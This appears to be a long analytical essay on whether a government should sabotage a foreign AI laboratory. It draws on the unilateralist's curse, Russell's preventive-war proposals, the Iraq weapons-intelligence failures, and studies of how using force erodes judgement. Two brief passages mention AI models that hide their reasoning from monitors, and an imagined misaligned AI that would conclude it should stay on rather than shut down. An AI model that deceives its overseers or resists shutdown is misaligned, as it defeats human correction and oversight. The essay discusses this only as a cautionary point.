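A rule of deference would also have stopped people who were right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands long before most of them accepted the reason, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle throughout history might not have made things better. In the 2013 version of their paper, they call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

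"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several possible explanations for why lone dissenters seem to have often done good. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse, which makes unilateral action too common, was a useful correction. People may also remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget a larger number who did harm. And whether a majority would have opposed a dissenter may depend on who gets a vote. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to do so, but a vote that included the public might have supported Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked them.

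Galileo and Semmelweis are weak precedents for sabotage. Other people could examine their claims and reject them, and a mistaken astronomer does little damage. Petrov acted independently by declining to sound an alarm that might have led to a nuclear war. Even the post that defends unilateral action calls for particular caution in sharing weapons technology, though it treats well-meaning individuals as a minor part of that problem.

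The minister has a better argument, that the other governments may not have thought carefully before holding back. If their leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, they haven't estimated the value of sabotage at all, so their inaction is weak evidence that sabotage is a mistake. This argument seems right, but it also means that the minister should find governments or independent experts who have examined the danger and learn what they concluded about using force. Many people who take extinction seriously oppose unilateral attacks, so the minister cannot attribute all the disagreement to ignorance.

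The laboratory is also acting unilaterally. It is imposing a risk on everyone because its directors think the risk worth taking, and if a dozen laboratories could build the same system, the most optimistic may build it first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, applies this point to developers. He thinks that institutions often reduce the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite some doubts, because years of trials will check for side effects. But he regards future AI as a new technology that is poorly regulated and carries a small chance of an enormous disaster. People have little experience of such disasters, so they rely on theoretical models, which produce wildly different estimates. He thinks developers in this position should not trust their own first judgement.

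This is a good reason to take the decision away from the laboratory, but not to give it to whichever government is most alarmed. That government is also working from models with little experience behind them, and no later stage of testing would catch its mistake. If both sides may act alone, the most optimistic laboratory builds the system and the most pessimistic government attacks it. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a wasteful tug-of-war between actors who disagree. They also suggest that if a country wants a vote but intends to go ahead with its project whatever the result, the others might fairly exclude it. Governments that fear the laboratory could similarly decide among themselves, without giving its home country a veto, so that the most frightened government would not decide alone.

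### What a brilliant forecaster should do

In his blog essay *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander (2026) asks what people should do if they really can predict the future better than others. He starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones whose policies will kill thousands. One reason for the rule is that the assassin is probably wrong about what would follow. Alexander adds a reason that applies even to "a brilliant forecaster" who correctly foresees an orderly succession by a better ruler. Far more people believe they have this gift than actually do. The forecaster should either suspect self-deception or recognise that the only stable arrangement is for everyone, including the few who really have the gift, to refuse to act on such foresight. Otherwise every leader would face constant assassination attempts, and the country would either collapse or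 become a security state.

The curse is a reason for actors to lower their estimates. Alexander's second reason would apply even if an actor's estimate were perfect. Nobody else can distinguish the true forecaster from the impostors, so permitting one to use force in practice permits them all. Without that permission, people who could have been saved will die when a forecaster is right, as will sometimes happen. The minister might object that a rule's benefits in later cases can make up for some losses, but not for the loss of all humanity, because there would be no later cases. But attacking a nuclear-armed state also risks catastrophe, and a general permission would lead to more such attacks.

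Alexander has more trouble explaining when such a rule stops applying. He starts with the principle of acting as if everyone would follow one's example, but finds that it would require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would be better. He then tries "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm", which requires him to say when a norm is functioning. Several people have recently tried to kill President Trump, and Alexander does not think that these attempts, or even a successful one, would justify retaliation by Republicans. He expects that someone would disagree, and suspects that deciding whether a norm is functioning may require common sense.

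Alexander ends up allowing people to break a norm only if it has failed in a way that would let an enemy take advantage of them for cooperating. Under this exception, Ukraine can keep its army, but Alexander can't publish misinformation just because other bloggers do. He then wonders how much a person must be losing before the exception applies. He thinks losing 10% of his subscribers by being honest would not be enough, and he doubts that any particular number would turn a forbidden act into a permitted one.

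The essay concerns two milder disputes, over working for the less irresponsible AI companies and over campaigning against AI through mass politics. The difficulty is worse for sabotage. States already sabotage one another in secret, so a minister looking for signs that the norm against it has failed will easily find some. The laboratory has at most broken a different norm, against reckless research, and has not attacked anybody. Breaking that norm would not show that the norm against sabotage has stopped working, though the minister could say that the laboratory defected first by endangering everyone.

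In *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, the writer TFD replies that such rules should depend on what the person acting believes. A rule against working for a company that is likely to cause extinction would then apply only to people who believe the company will do so, and an engineer who sincerely thinks the system is safe would not have broken it. TFD suggests that a critic who thinks the engineer is mistaken should say so instead of accusing the engineer of crossing a moral line.

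One reader of TFD's post objected that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short and clear, and that it cannot coordinate a community once it has many exceptions. TFD answered that most people already take it to forbid something closer to murder, an intentional killing without a justification such as proportionate self-defence. Another commenter thought that a rule has to bind people with different beliefs, including those convinced that it is wrong in their own case.

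If the rule forbids intentional damage, a saboteur breaks it, because he plainly intends the damage. If it also excuses anyone who believes the attack is justified, it stops restraining the confident people it was meant to restrain. TFD does not propose such an excuse, but the exception for self-defence leaves room for one, since the minister will say that sabotage defends humanity. The attacker's belief may reduce the blame afterwards, but it should not make the attack permissible.

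### What Russell and von Neumann said about the Soviet Union

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war came, he feared a German atomic bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. credit this disclosure with triggering the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the weapon, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively.

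Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some very clever people considered using that advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. The best known is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. What he said was more complicated than the call for preventive nuclear war that people often attribute to him.

In September 1945, Russell wrote to a friend that an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but called it "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". In public he wanted the Soviet Union threatened with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy or joined a world government. In December 1947 he proposed that a powerful alliance tell the Russians "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think they would give way, and that the world could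 survive the war if they did not. Hayhurst (1991), in *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric Before and After Stalin's Death*, counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which he proposed pressuring the Soviet Union in this way.

Russell went further in a private letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, an American who shared his views. "Communism must be wiped out", he wrote, and "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." That November, answering a question at a talk at Westminster School in London, he said that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, the alternatives were war before it had the bomb, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. His answer was conditional, and in the talk itself he recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win. Nigel Lawson, who heard the answer as a pupil and later became Britain's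 finance minister, nevertheless remembered it decades afterwards as a plain call for a nuclear attack.

Scholars disagree about whether this counts as advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell advocated a conditional form of it, and that in public he usually expected the threat to work. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, answers that threatening war in order to prevent one is not the same as advocating it. Russell's own accounts conflict. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a "Communist invention", and in 1956 he reportedly said that his proposal was the worst thing he had ever said. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (reprinted in The Spectator,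 1996). He explained that he had favoured pressure, with war if the Russians kept refusing, because nobody can make a threat without being ready to carry it out.

Russell repeatedly urged the West to threaten war and accepted that it might have to fight, but there is no record of him publicly calling for an unconditional attack. The distinction matters morally, but Soviet civilians would still have faced war if he had misjudged how Stalin would respond. By May 1948, he expected a refusal.

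The evidence about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, is much thinner. People quote him as saying of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He then supposedly made the same point about the hour. Blitz treats this as real advocacy of preventive war, because it set no condition that the Russians could have met. But Blitz takes the remark from a book by William Poundstone, who found it in a biography by Steve Heims. Heims relied on an article in *Life* published after von Neumann's death. The remark may well be accurate, but no speech or letter by von Neumann backs it up, and it doesn't give his reasons.

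Russell recorded his reasoning, and some of his predictions were wrong. In 1945 he expected another war that would begin with the total destruction of London. In 1948 he listed six possible futures. He thought it unlikely that the world would settle into two stable blocs, and highly improbable that Russia would return to capitalism. Blitz points out that both happened, in that order. Russell wrote that he expected a war, and among the outcomes he thought worth ranking, he ranked an early war ending in American victory second, behind an agreed division of the world.

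The fact that no nuclear war happened does not prove that Russell overrated the danger, and Petrov's false alarm suggests that luck played some part. A stronger criticism is that Russell did not test his view against the best alternative. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan had argued for patient containment and warned that tactless threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down. Russell's policy depended on how the Soviets would react to a threat, yet Blitz finds no sign that he publicly answered Kennan. Russell also faced a deadline, since his plan made sense only while America had a nuclear monopoly. A minister who thinks the laboratory is months from superintelligence is under the same pressure, and has the same reason not to examine the case for patience.

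### Iraq's missing weapons

Russell had only an essayist's knowledge of Soviet plans, whereas the American government in 2003 had spies, satellites and thousands of analysts. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which Blitz quotes, said that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and reserved a right to act even when it was uncertain when or where an enemy would attack. The document called this preemptive, but much of what it described was preventive force.

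In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The investigators they sent found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

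The errors were closely correlated. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had interviewed him and other agencies repeated his story, so most of the agreement among the reports came from one man. The war also went ahead despite informed dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and specialists at the Energy Department, who knew most about the equipment, thought that aluminium tubes supposedly meant for enriching uranium were better suited to making rockets.

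Several governments that opposed the invasion of Iraq also suspected that it had forbidden weapons, but they wanted to give United Nations inspectors more time. The governments that went to war were the ones that rated war most highly, as the curse predicts, although honest error may not have been the only cause. Intelligence about an AI laboratory would probably be harder to gather, because inspectors can establish that a stockpile of nerve gas isn't there, but they can't yet establish whether an unfinished AI system would be uncontrollable.

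### Why the record cannot supply an error rate

The cases of Rotblat, Russell and Iraq cannot show that confident people usually exaggerate dangers, because people remember these cases for having gone wrong. An intelligence service might make a hundred confident judgements and get ninety right. If each of the ten failures leads to a public inquiry, while the successes remain secret or seem too obvious to mention, someone who reads only the inquiries will think that the service is always wrong.

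People also remember times when a threat was underestimated. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much further advanced than Western agencies had realised, and the embarrassment made analysts more ready in 2002 to assume that Iraq was hiding something. Russell justified his threats by pointing to the disastrous results of Britain and France's appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s, which he had himself supported. Almost anyone can find a famous mistake to justify what they already want to do. And when force does prevent a disaster, critics can say that the disaster was never going to happen.

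A fair test of an actor's confidence would record every confident prediction in advance, with a probability, and later score all of them, including those about dangers that came to nothing and attacks that nobody launched. A minister can ask the intelligence service for such a record, at least on questions such as how soon a foreign project will reach some technical goal. Nobody has a record of predicting whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, or whether sabotage would prevent it. The minister can still ask how many people reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, and what evidence the best-informed people who disagree have seen.

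## What using force does to the judgement of those who use it

Suppose the minister's forecasts are sound and the sabotage sets the foreign laboratory back a year. Six months later, the intelligence service finds a second laboratory, and the same minister must decide how to respond. By then the minister has ordered one attack and escaped punishment for it, has 1,000 deaths to justify, and commands a trained team that is now idle.

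The argument from erosion of judgement is about this second decision. It is consequentialist because it doesn't treat force as wrong in itself but counts the change in the decision-maker as one of the effects of using force, the term *e* in the calculation of expected lives. If the first attack makes the minister more willing to attack and worse at judging when to, every later estimate becomes less reliable. People who do such calculations usually assume that they will be equally good at them next year.

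People can become readier to act without becoming worse judges of when to act. A surgeon who has performed a thousand operations is readier to operate than a student is, and usually knows better when not to. Evidence that violence makes people more violent therefore supports only half of the argument, since it doesn't show that they become worse at judging when to use force.

### Why taking power can feel like a duty

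In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people go wrong because they run on "corrupted hardware". Perhaps some of our ancestors overthrew corrupt leaders in the sincere belief that they would rule better, then used their power for their own benefit and left more descendants. Those descendants would inherit both the sincerity and the tendency to turn selfish once in power. If this is true, the feeling that one ought to take control for everyone's sake is poor evidence that everyone would benefit.

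Yudkowsky concludes that people need a rule against cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". A rule with an exception for cases where the benefit seemed real would stop nobody, since everyone thinks the benefit is real in their own case. He calls this consequentialism "at one meta-level up", because it tells humans not to think that the end justifies the means on the grounds that they get awful results when they do. He would not impose the same rule on a society of AIs that estimated consequences accurately and had no tendency to be corrupted by power.

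The evolutionary explanation is a conjecture. The rule could be justified without it if people who take power for the common good usually do go wrong, but the famous examples of this are a biased sample.

In a companion essay, *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky adds a second reason for such rules. Some actions are "black swan bets", which usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person deciding never considered. Someone who wins the first few bets will probably make another. Sabotage could easily be such a bet, since a government might wreck three foreign projects without consequences and then start a war by wrecking the fourth.

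Yudkowsky thinks a minister can't solve this problem by adding *e* to the formula to account for these dangers, because the reasoning behind that correction may be corrupt too. He compares it to the reasoning of an unfinished AI whose goals have gone wrong without its programmers noticing. The programmers would want the AI to shut down automatically if it ever decided that deceiving them was right, without reconsidering first, because an AI with the wrong goals would probably conclude that it should stay on.

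This is a fair criticism of anyone who estimates *e* just before an attack. Yudkowsky himself warns people not to wait until they are really tempted before asking whether they are cleverer than their ethics. But the criticism does not rule out using an estimate that other people made years earlier, when they had no particular laboratory in mind and nothing to gain from the answer.

### How people and institutions change

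The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for what they do. They may give the act a milder name, compare it with something worse, or pass the responsibility to a superior. They may also play down the harm, blame the victims, or see them as less than human. Above all, they may tell themselves that the act serves a worthy cause. Some of this is already visible in the debate about AI. In the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", "malfunction" is a mild word for sabotage.

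Not hating anyone at the laboratory probably gives the minister little protection from all this, even if it makes him feel safe. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that thinking of people as less than human makes it easier to hurt them for gain, but makes no such difference when the attacker thinks that hurting them is morally right. Another team successfully replicated the study in 2024. Someone who believes that sabotage will save humanity can go ahead while fully recognising that the victims are human.

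Once people have died, the minister also has a reason to keep believing that the attack was necessary. Suppose new evidence suggests that the first laboratory's system would never have worked. To accept it, the minister would have to admit killing a thousand people for nothing. The minister may therefore reject the evidence and overestimate the danger from the second laboratory, which uses a similar design.

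After an agency carries out sabotage, the average opinion of force within it can shift in a few years even if nobody there changes their mind. Officials who objected to the sabotage may resign or be passed over, while those who planned it successfully are promoted, and the agency will attract recruits who like that kind of work. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has a similar worry about labs that plan to disable their rivals.

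Secrecy makes all of this harder to correct. Only a few people will know about the operation, most of them because they helped to plan it, and outsiders can't criticise a decision they haven't heard of. The sociologist Donatella della Porta has studied extreme cases of this, such as the underground groups that left-wing militants formed in Italy and West Germany in the 1970s. As secrecy and police pursuit cut members off from former sympathisers, they came to depend on one another for their view of the world. They put more and more of their effort into keeping the group going, and their writings made less sense to outsiders.

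Della Porta's work bears directly on judgement, but it doesn't separate cause from selection very well. People willing to go underground were probably more extreme than their friends beforehand, and the groups best known to historians are the ones that went on to kill. A government department also differs from these groups because it has budgets to defend and elections to face. The groups are more like a handful of private individuals plotting against an AI company than like a minister, although a small secret committee inside a government may have something in common with both.

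### Weber's warning

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that politicians could neither avoid force nor control everything it led to. In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation", which Finlay discusses, he said that whoever takes up politics enters into relations with "the satanic powers that lurk in every act of violence". He meant that leaders have to work through ordinary people, some of them vengeful or greedy, and must answer for what those people do with the power they receive. But he also held that a politician who refuses to resist evil by force is responsible for its spread.

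Finlay develops this into a definition of violence, in which an attacker intends both to harm a target and to remove the target's means of escape or defence. He therefore thinks that violence puts bystanders at the attacker's mercy too.

Two of Finlay's conclusions matter for *e*. Leaders who authorise force also equip unscrupulous people, who may use the means for their own purposes. He also thinks that people who have accepted ordinary violence will find it harder to refuse torture and terrorism, because these intensify something already present in ordinary violence. In the minister's case, the sabotage team will still exist next year, and somebody will suggest another use for it.

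This argument is about the nature of violence, however, and doesn't show how often people who use limited force go on to use worse kinds. Some police forces have carried guns for generations without adopting torture.

In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali argues from the history of many countries that torture damages the organisations that use it. Interrogators who can beat a suspect neglect the slower skills of investigation. They compete with one another for confessions, start to ignore their superiors, and torture more kinds of people than anyone first intended. The agency ends up knowing less than before, which erodes its judgement.

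His evidence consists of historical cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and agencies that turn to torture may already have been badly run. Destroying equipment is also different from torturing prisoners. Still, an intelligence service that can destroy a suspicious laboratory has less reason to do the tedious work of finding out what happens inside it.

### Woodlice and sunk costs

Experimenters can't ask people to kill one another, so Andy Martens and his colleagues used woodlice. Participants believed they were feeding live bugs into an extermination machine made from a coffee grinder, but no bugs came to harm.

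In an experiment that Lewis (2010) summarises in *Crossing the Line*, participants began by putting either one bug or five into a grinder and then continued at their own pace. Those who started with five went on to kill more, but only if they thought the killing was real. This suggests that the effect came from killing, not just from practice with the machine.

By asking for five bugs, the experimenter may have signalled that killing a lot of them was fine. Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, therefore gave everyone the same instructions and two 12-second rounds. Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, reports that 50 students took part. Those who believed the bugs were dying killed an average of 4.6 in the first round and 5.4 in the second, while those who knew it was a simulation put in about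 5.5 both times.

The students who thought they were killing ended up at about the same level as those who knew they were not. They may have started with some reluctance and lost it within half a minute, without acquiring any special appetite for killing. The researchers suggest that people become desensitised and want to justify what they have already done because they cannot undo it.

These results are interesting but limited. The 2012 study was small, the same researchers had done the earlier work, and there seem to be no independent replications. The experiments also measured only readiness. The students never had to make a decision they could get right or wrong, so their judgement may have been as good in the second round as in the first.

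In a later study of obedience that used a similar task, researchers ordered people to grind bugs. They found that participants tended to stand by an initial agreement even when it contradicted their own values, as Neuroscience News reports in *Moral Conundrums*. If officials behave the same way, those who agreed to help plan an attack may be unreliable judges of whether to call it off.

The best experimental evidence about judgement comes from *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019), a study of sunk costs. People often continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it, even though they can't recover the investment. The study tested whether they also do this when continuing is wrong.

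In one experiment, 391 people imagined developing a drug that they could finish only by killing laboratory monkeys. They then learned that another company was already selling a better and cheaper one. Some read that they had killed 900 monkeys and had 100 to go, and others that they had killed none and would need to kill 100. Both groups had to decide whether to kill 100 monkeys for a drug that nobody needed. People were more willing to go ahead if they had already killed 900, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect. The difference was about 0.3 when the project used pine trees instead of monkeys.

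A second experiment, with 518 people, replaced the drug with an unnecessary road and the monkeys with people's homes. Having already bulldozed 900 homes had an effect of about 0.8 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.4 for plots of government land. Sunk costs might matter more when the act is wrong, which would be alarming, but Meyers and colleagues are cautious about this. The difference was statistically significant only in the road experiment, and monkeys or homes may be a bigger investment than trees or weeds.

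Another 683 people judged whether continuing would be morally acceptable. Those who read about past killing or demolition found it more acceptable, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The past harm therefore changed their moral opinion as well as what they were prepared to do. This is close to what the erosion argument predicts, although the participants were reading stories online and the researchers excluded hundreds more who failed simple comprehension questions. The study also tested only the continuation of a single project, so it doesn't show whether the bias would carry over to a new target.

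Meyers and colleagues suggest that sunk costs may help explain the CIA's harsh interrogation programme after the September 2001 attacks. The agency spent well over $300 million on it, not counting staff costs. Three months after interrogations began, there were already reports that the techniques were not preventing attacks, yet the programme went on for years. Officials may have been reluctant to admit that they had mistreated people for nothing, but some may have sincerely disagreed with the reports.

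### What combat does to soldiers

Studies of soldiers have much larger samples and measure real violence. *Violent offending by UK military personnel deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan* (Macmanus, Dean and colleagues, 2013) linked the records of 13,856 randomly selected serving and former personnel to the national database of criminal offences. Among men who had deployed in a combat role, 6.3% had offended violently, compared with 2.4% of those deployed in other roles. Much of the gap came from differences between the men themselves, but after the researchers adjusted for these, the rate was still 1.53 times as high in combat roles (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.03). Deployment itself made no independent difference to the rate of violent offending.

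Selection makes the effect of using force hard to isolate, because an army may put its most aggressive recruits into combat roles. *UK military personnel at increased risk of violent offending*, from King's College London, reports that the strongest risk factors were a history of violence before enlistment, youth and low rank. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Traumatic experiences and heavy drinking also went with higher rates of violence, so some of the apparent effect of using force may be an effect of being shot at.

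Two American studies used army assignments to try to avoid selection bias, and they reached opposite results. Cesur, Sabia and Tekin (2020), in *Post-9/11 War Deployments Increased Crime among Veterans*, treated deployment as close to random among servicemen of the same rank and occupation. Using two national surveys from 2007 and 2008, they found that combat substantially increased violent and property crime. The increase in violent crime appeared largest among those who had come under enemy fire.

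In *The Effects of Combat Deployments on Veterans’ Outcomes* (2024), Bruhn, Greenberg and colleagues used official records to follow 157,415 newly enlisted men whom the army had assigned almost at random to different brigades, some of which went to war sooner or for longer. An average deployment of ten months had no statistically significant effect on whether a man went to prison within eight years, and the estimates ruled out all but a very small increase in dismissals for misconduct. Men whose brigades suffered heavier casualties did no worse on either measure.

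The second study seems more trustworthy on imprisonment, because it is larger and new recruits have almost no say in where the army sends them. The two results may still be partly compatible, since people can admit in a survey to crimes that never lead to prison. Bruhn and colleagues also suggest that the extensive support available to American veterans may have prevented some of the harm. Neither study suggests that violence ruins most of those who use it. Even in the British study, nearly 94% of the men who had deployed in combat roles had no violent offence on record from the period studied.

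*The Political Legacies of Combat*, an Israeli study by Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik, is more relevant to the minister's problem than assault convictions, which are weak evidence of whether someone would make a good decision about war. The Israeli army uses health rankings to decide who is eligible for combat, and the study used those rankings to separate the effect of combat from existing differences in who volunteers for it. Combat hardened soldiers' attitudes towards the enemy, reduced their support for negotiation and compromise, and made them likely to vote for more hawkish parties.

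If ministers react as these soldiers did, a government that has used force will be less willing to try alternatives the next time. That would matter a great deal for AI, where a lasting solution probably requires an agreement between rivals. But the soldiers' harder attitude isn't necessarily mistaken, because they had seen the conflict at close range and may have learned something true about the chances of compromise. To show that their judgement had become worse, someone would have to compare their predictions with what later happened.

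The effect can also run in the opposite direction. *In Israel, intense combat spurs peace activism*, an openDemocracy article on the same researchers' work, reports that intense combat can turn soldiers into activists against the occupation. Violence can revolt those who use it, and a minister shaken by the first 1,000 deaths might become more careful.

### Putting a number on *e*

The simplest way to estimate *e* is to multiply how much the first attack raises the chance of a later, wrongful use of force by how much that use would add to the risk of catastrophe. If the first attack raises that chance by 10 percentage points, and the wrongful use would add 10 points of risk, *e* is a tenth of 10 points, or 1 point. In the minister's example, sabotage cuts the risk by half a point before erosion is counted, so subtracting 1 point turns an expected 40 million lives saved into 40 million lost.

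Percentage points and percentages are easy to confuse here. If the chance of a wrongful attack was 5% to begin with, making it 10% *more likely* raises it only to 5.5%, and *e* comes to 0.05 points, which the minister would hardly notice.

Nobody has measured either number for a government. This table shows how much depends on them. It assumes that a government which has never attacked a laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly attacking one in the next decade, and that doing so would add 10 points of risk. The multipliers are the British estimate for combat roles and the two ends of its confidence interval, with a row for no effect. The British estimate is about violent crime, and there is no good reason to think it applies to cabinets, so it only illustrates what a moderate effect would do.

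| Effect of the first attack on the chance of a wrongful one | Chance of a wrongful attack | *e* | Expected lives, to the nearest 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 | 40.0 million saved |
| 1.15 times | 5.75% | 0.075 points | 34.0 million saved |
| 1.53 times | 7.65% | 0.265 points | 18.8 million saved |
| 2.03 times | 10.15% | 0.515 points | 1.2 million lost |

So an effect that roughly doubles the chance of a wrongful attack would cancel the gain, and one that raises the chance by half would cancel about half the gain. But the assumption of 10 points is harsh, because it means that one wrongful attack in ten would cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction that would not otherwise have happened. That might be reasonable for attacks on a nuclear-armed state but seems much too high for sabotage of a small company. At 1 point, *e* would be ten times smaller and sabotage would be the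 better choice in every row. Erosion alone therefore doesn't defeat the minister's case unless the gain from the attack is small or a mistaken attack would be extremely dangerous.

The simple product may be too low, because the government could face several decisions in the next decade, each with its own chance of error. Some errors will not involve force, as when a government that has disabled its rivals trusts itself to build the same system. On the other hand, *e* would be negative for a minister who learned caution from the first attack. The value of *e* should also exclude the rival's reaction, which is already part of *b*.

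### Does the argument forbid all force?

If violence damages the judgement of those who use it, it presumably damaged the judgement of the people who fought Hitler. An argument that forbade them to fight on that ground would go too far. Finlay notes that pacifists do argue this way, holding that violent means tend to pollute whatever ends they serve.

Yudkowsky discusses an awkward case of sabotage against a rival's dangerous research. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry, the *Hydro*, to stop a shipment of heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. A watchman found them on board, believed their story that they were escaping from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. The sinking killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky thinks that Germany very likely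 wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he "can't say a word against it". He also doubts that he could endorse absolute rules that hold regardless of what a person knows.

The erosion argument is consistent with such a case because *e* is only one term in a sum. Against an army that has already invaded, force may prevent enough harm to outweigh even a large *e*. For the Norwegians, *e* may also have been fairly small, because there would be no more heavy water to sink once the occupation ended. The minister's campaign has no such end, because somebody will always be starting another AI project.

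If the rule allows exceptions, a confident minister will claim one, and Yudkowsky does not say exactly where the exceptions begin. But few people would accept a rule that condemned all resistance to the Nazis, so it is probably better to admit that the argument is a matter of degree.

Another objection is that police officers and soldiers use force for a living and mostly keep their judgement. The evidence on veterans largely supports this. But a constable or a corporal applies rules that someone else wrote, faces an inquiry or a court martial for breaking them, and doesn't decide which countries to attack. Their example shows that people can keep their judgement when they use force within firm limits, whereas the minister would also be setting the limits.

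Ministers also act at a distance, and whatever happened to the students at the coffee grinder may not happen to someone who signs an order. That seems a good reason to expect less desensitisation. But distance doesn't remove the need to justify past decisions, which affected Meyers and colleagues' participants even though they only read a story. Distance could even make matters worse, because a minister who never meets the victims can more easily play down the harm.

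One objection is that standing by may corrupt people's judgement too. A government that does nothing while the laboratory carries on will want to believe that the danger was exaggerated. If it has spent years on negotiations, the sunk-cost bias may make it refuse to see that they have failed, and so favour inaction over force. Bandura's list applies as well, since officials can excuse inaction by passing responsibility to others. Some cautious officials may resemble the creatures Yudkowsky imagines with the opposite bias to ours, who overestimate how much their self-interested actions harm others and would need a rule telling them to act anyway.

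This objection is right that *e* should measure the difference in judgement between a government that has attacked and one that has stood by. The government that stood by could conceivably be the worse judge. But it can usually still change its mind, whereas nobody can bring back the thousand dead. This advantage of waiting disappears if the laboratory really is about to finish, so the minister will again insist that there is no time.

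### What might protect a decision-maker

Governments could guard against several of these mechanisms. Because people defend what they have done, whoever ordered the first attack should not decide on the second. A different minister, with different advisers, would not have a thousand deaths to justify. The government could also write down beforehand what it expects the sabotage to achieve and what would count as failure, and let outsiders compare this with the results. Meyers and colleagues mention research in which more people abandoned a failing project when stopping was presented as an action. An authorisation that expired after one operation would go further, because the attacks would stop unless someone approved another.

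A government could try to keep an institution's judgement from slowly eroding by disbanding the sabotage team after the operation and protecting the careers of officials who opposed it. It could also keep intelligence about laboratories in an agency that has no part in attacking them, so that nobody has a professional interest in finding another target. These measures are guesses based on how force is thought to erode judgement, since nobody can run experiments on governments. They also have drawbacks, because a new team will be less skilled and a new minister less well informed.

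Public rules might do more, since on one view Finlay describes, power is not arbitrary as long as effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Lawful force in ordinary policing can meet this standard, but a secret attack on a foreign laboratory hardly can, because the people there don't know the rules and have no court to complain to. Finlay adds that political violence is often a fight over who has the right to make the rules.

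Some people may hope to leave the decision to an AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that power would not corrupt a well-designed AI, because corruption by power is a biological adaptation. But he was describing a system that engineers had designed to have good values and whose estimates were accurate. Employees of the leading AI companies now describe models that have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. If a minister could trust an AI to decide whether to attack a laboratory, the laboratory could probably trust one too, and there would be much less reason to attack it.

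## Whether attacks on weapons research have worked

The minister's analysts guessed that sabotage would cut the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and that the rival's reaction would add back 1.5. The best check on such guesses is past cases where a government attacked someone's research and outsiders later found out what happened. There is no record of a government using force to stop a rival's superintelligence project, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which several countries have attacked since 1942.

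The delay from an attack is easy to overstate. Destroying a plant delays a bomb only if progress on the bomb depended on that plant, and only until the owners rebuild it or find another route. If a reactor takes five years to replace, but the bomb's designers need four more years anyway, losing the reactor delays the bomb by at most one year. An attack can also make the owners try harder, or persuade them to give up.

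### Heavy water in Norway

During the Second World War, the Allies feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German scientists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and depended on a single plant in occupied Norway for it. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the Allies believed that this plant was the main chokepoint of the German programme.

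British commandos failed to destroy the German-controlled heavy water plant at Vemork, Norway, in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs blew up its key equipment in February 1943 without killing anyone, but the Germans had it working again within months. That November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, which set production back by a few more months and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians. Germany then tried to ship the remaining heavy water home on the ferry *Hydro*, which saboteurs sank in 1944.

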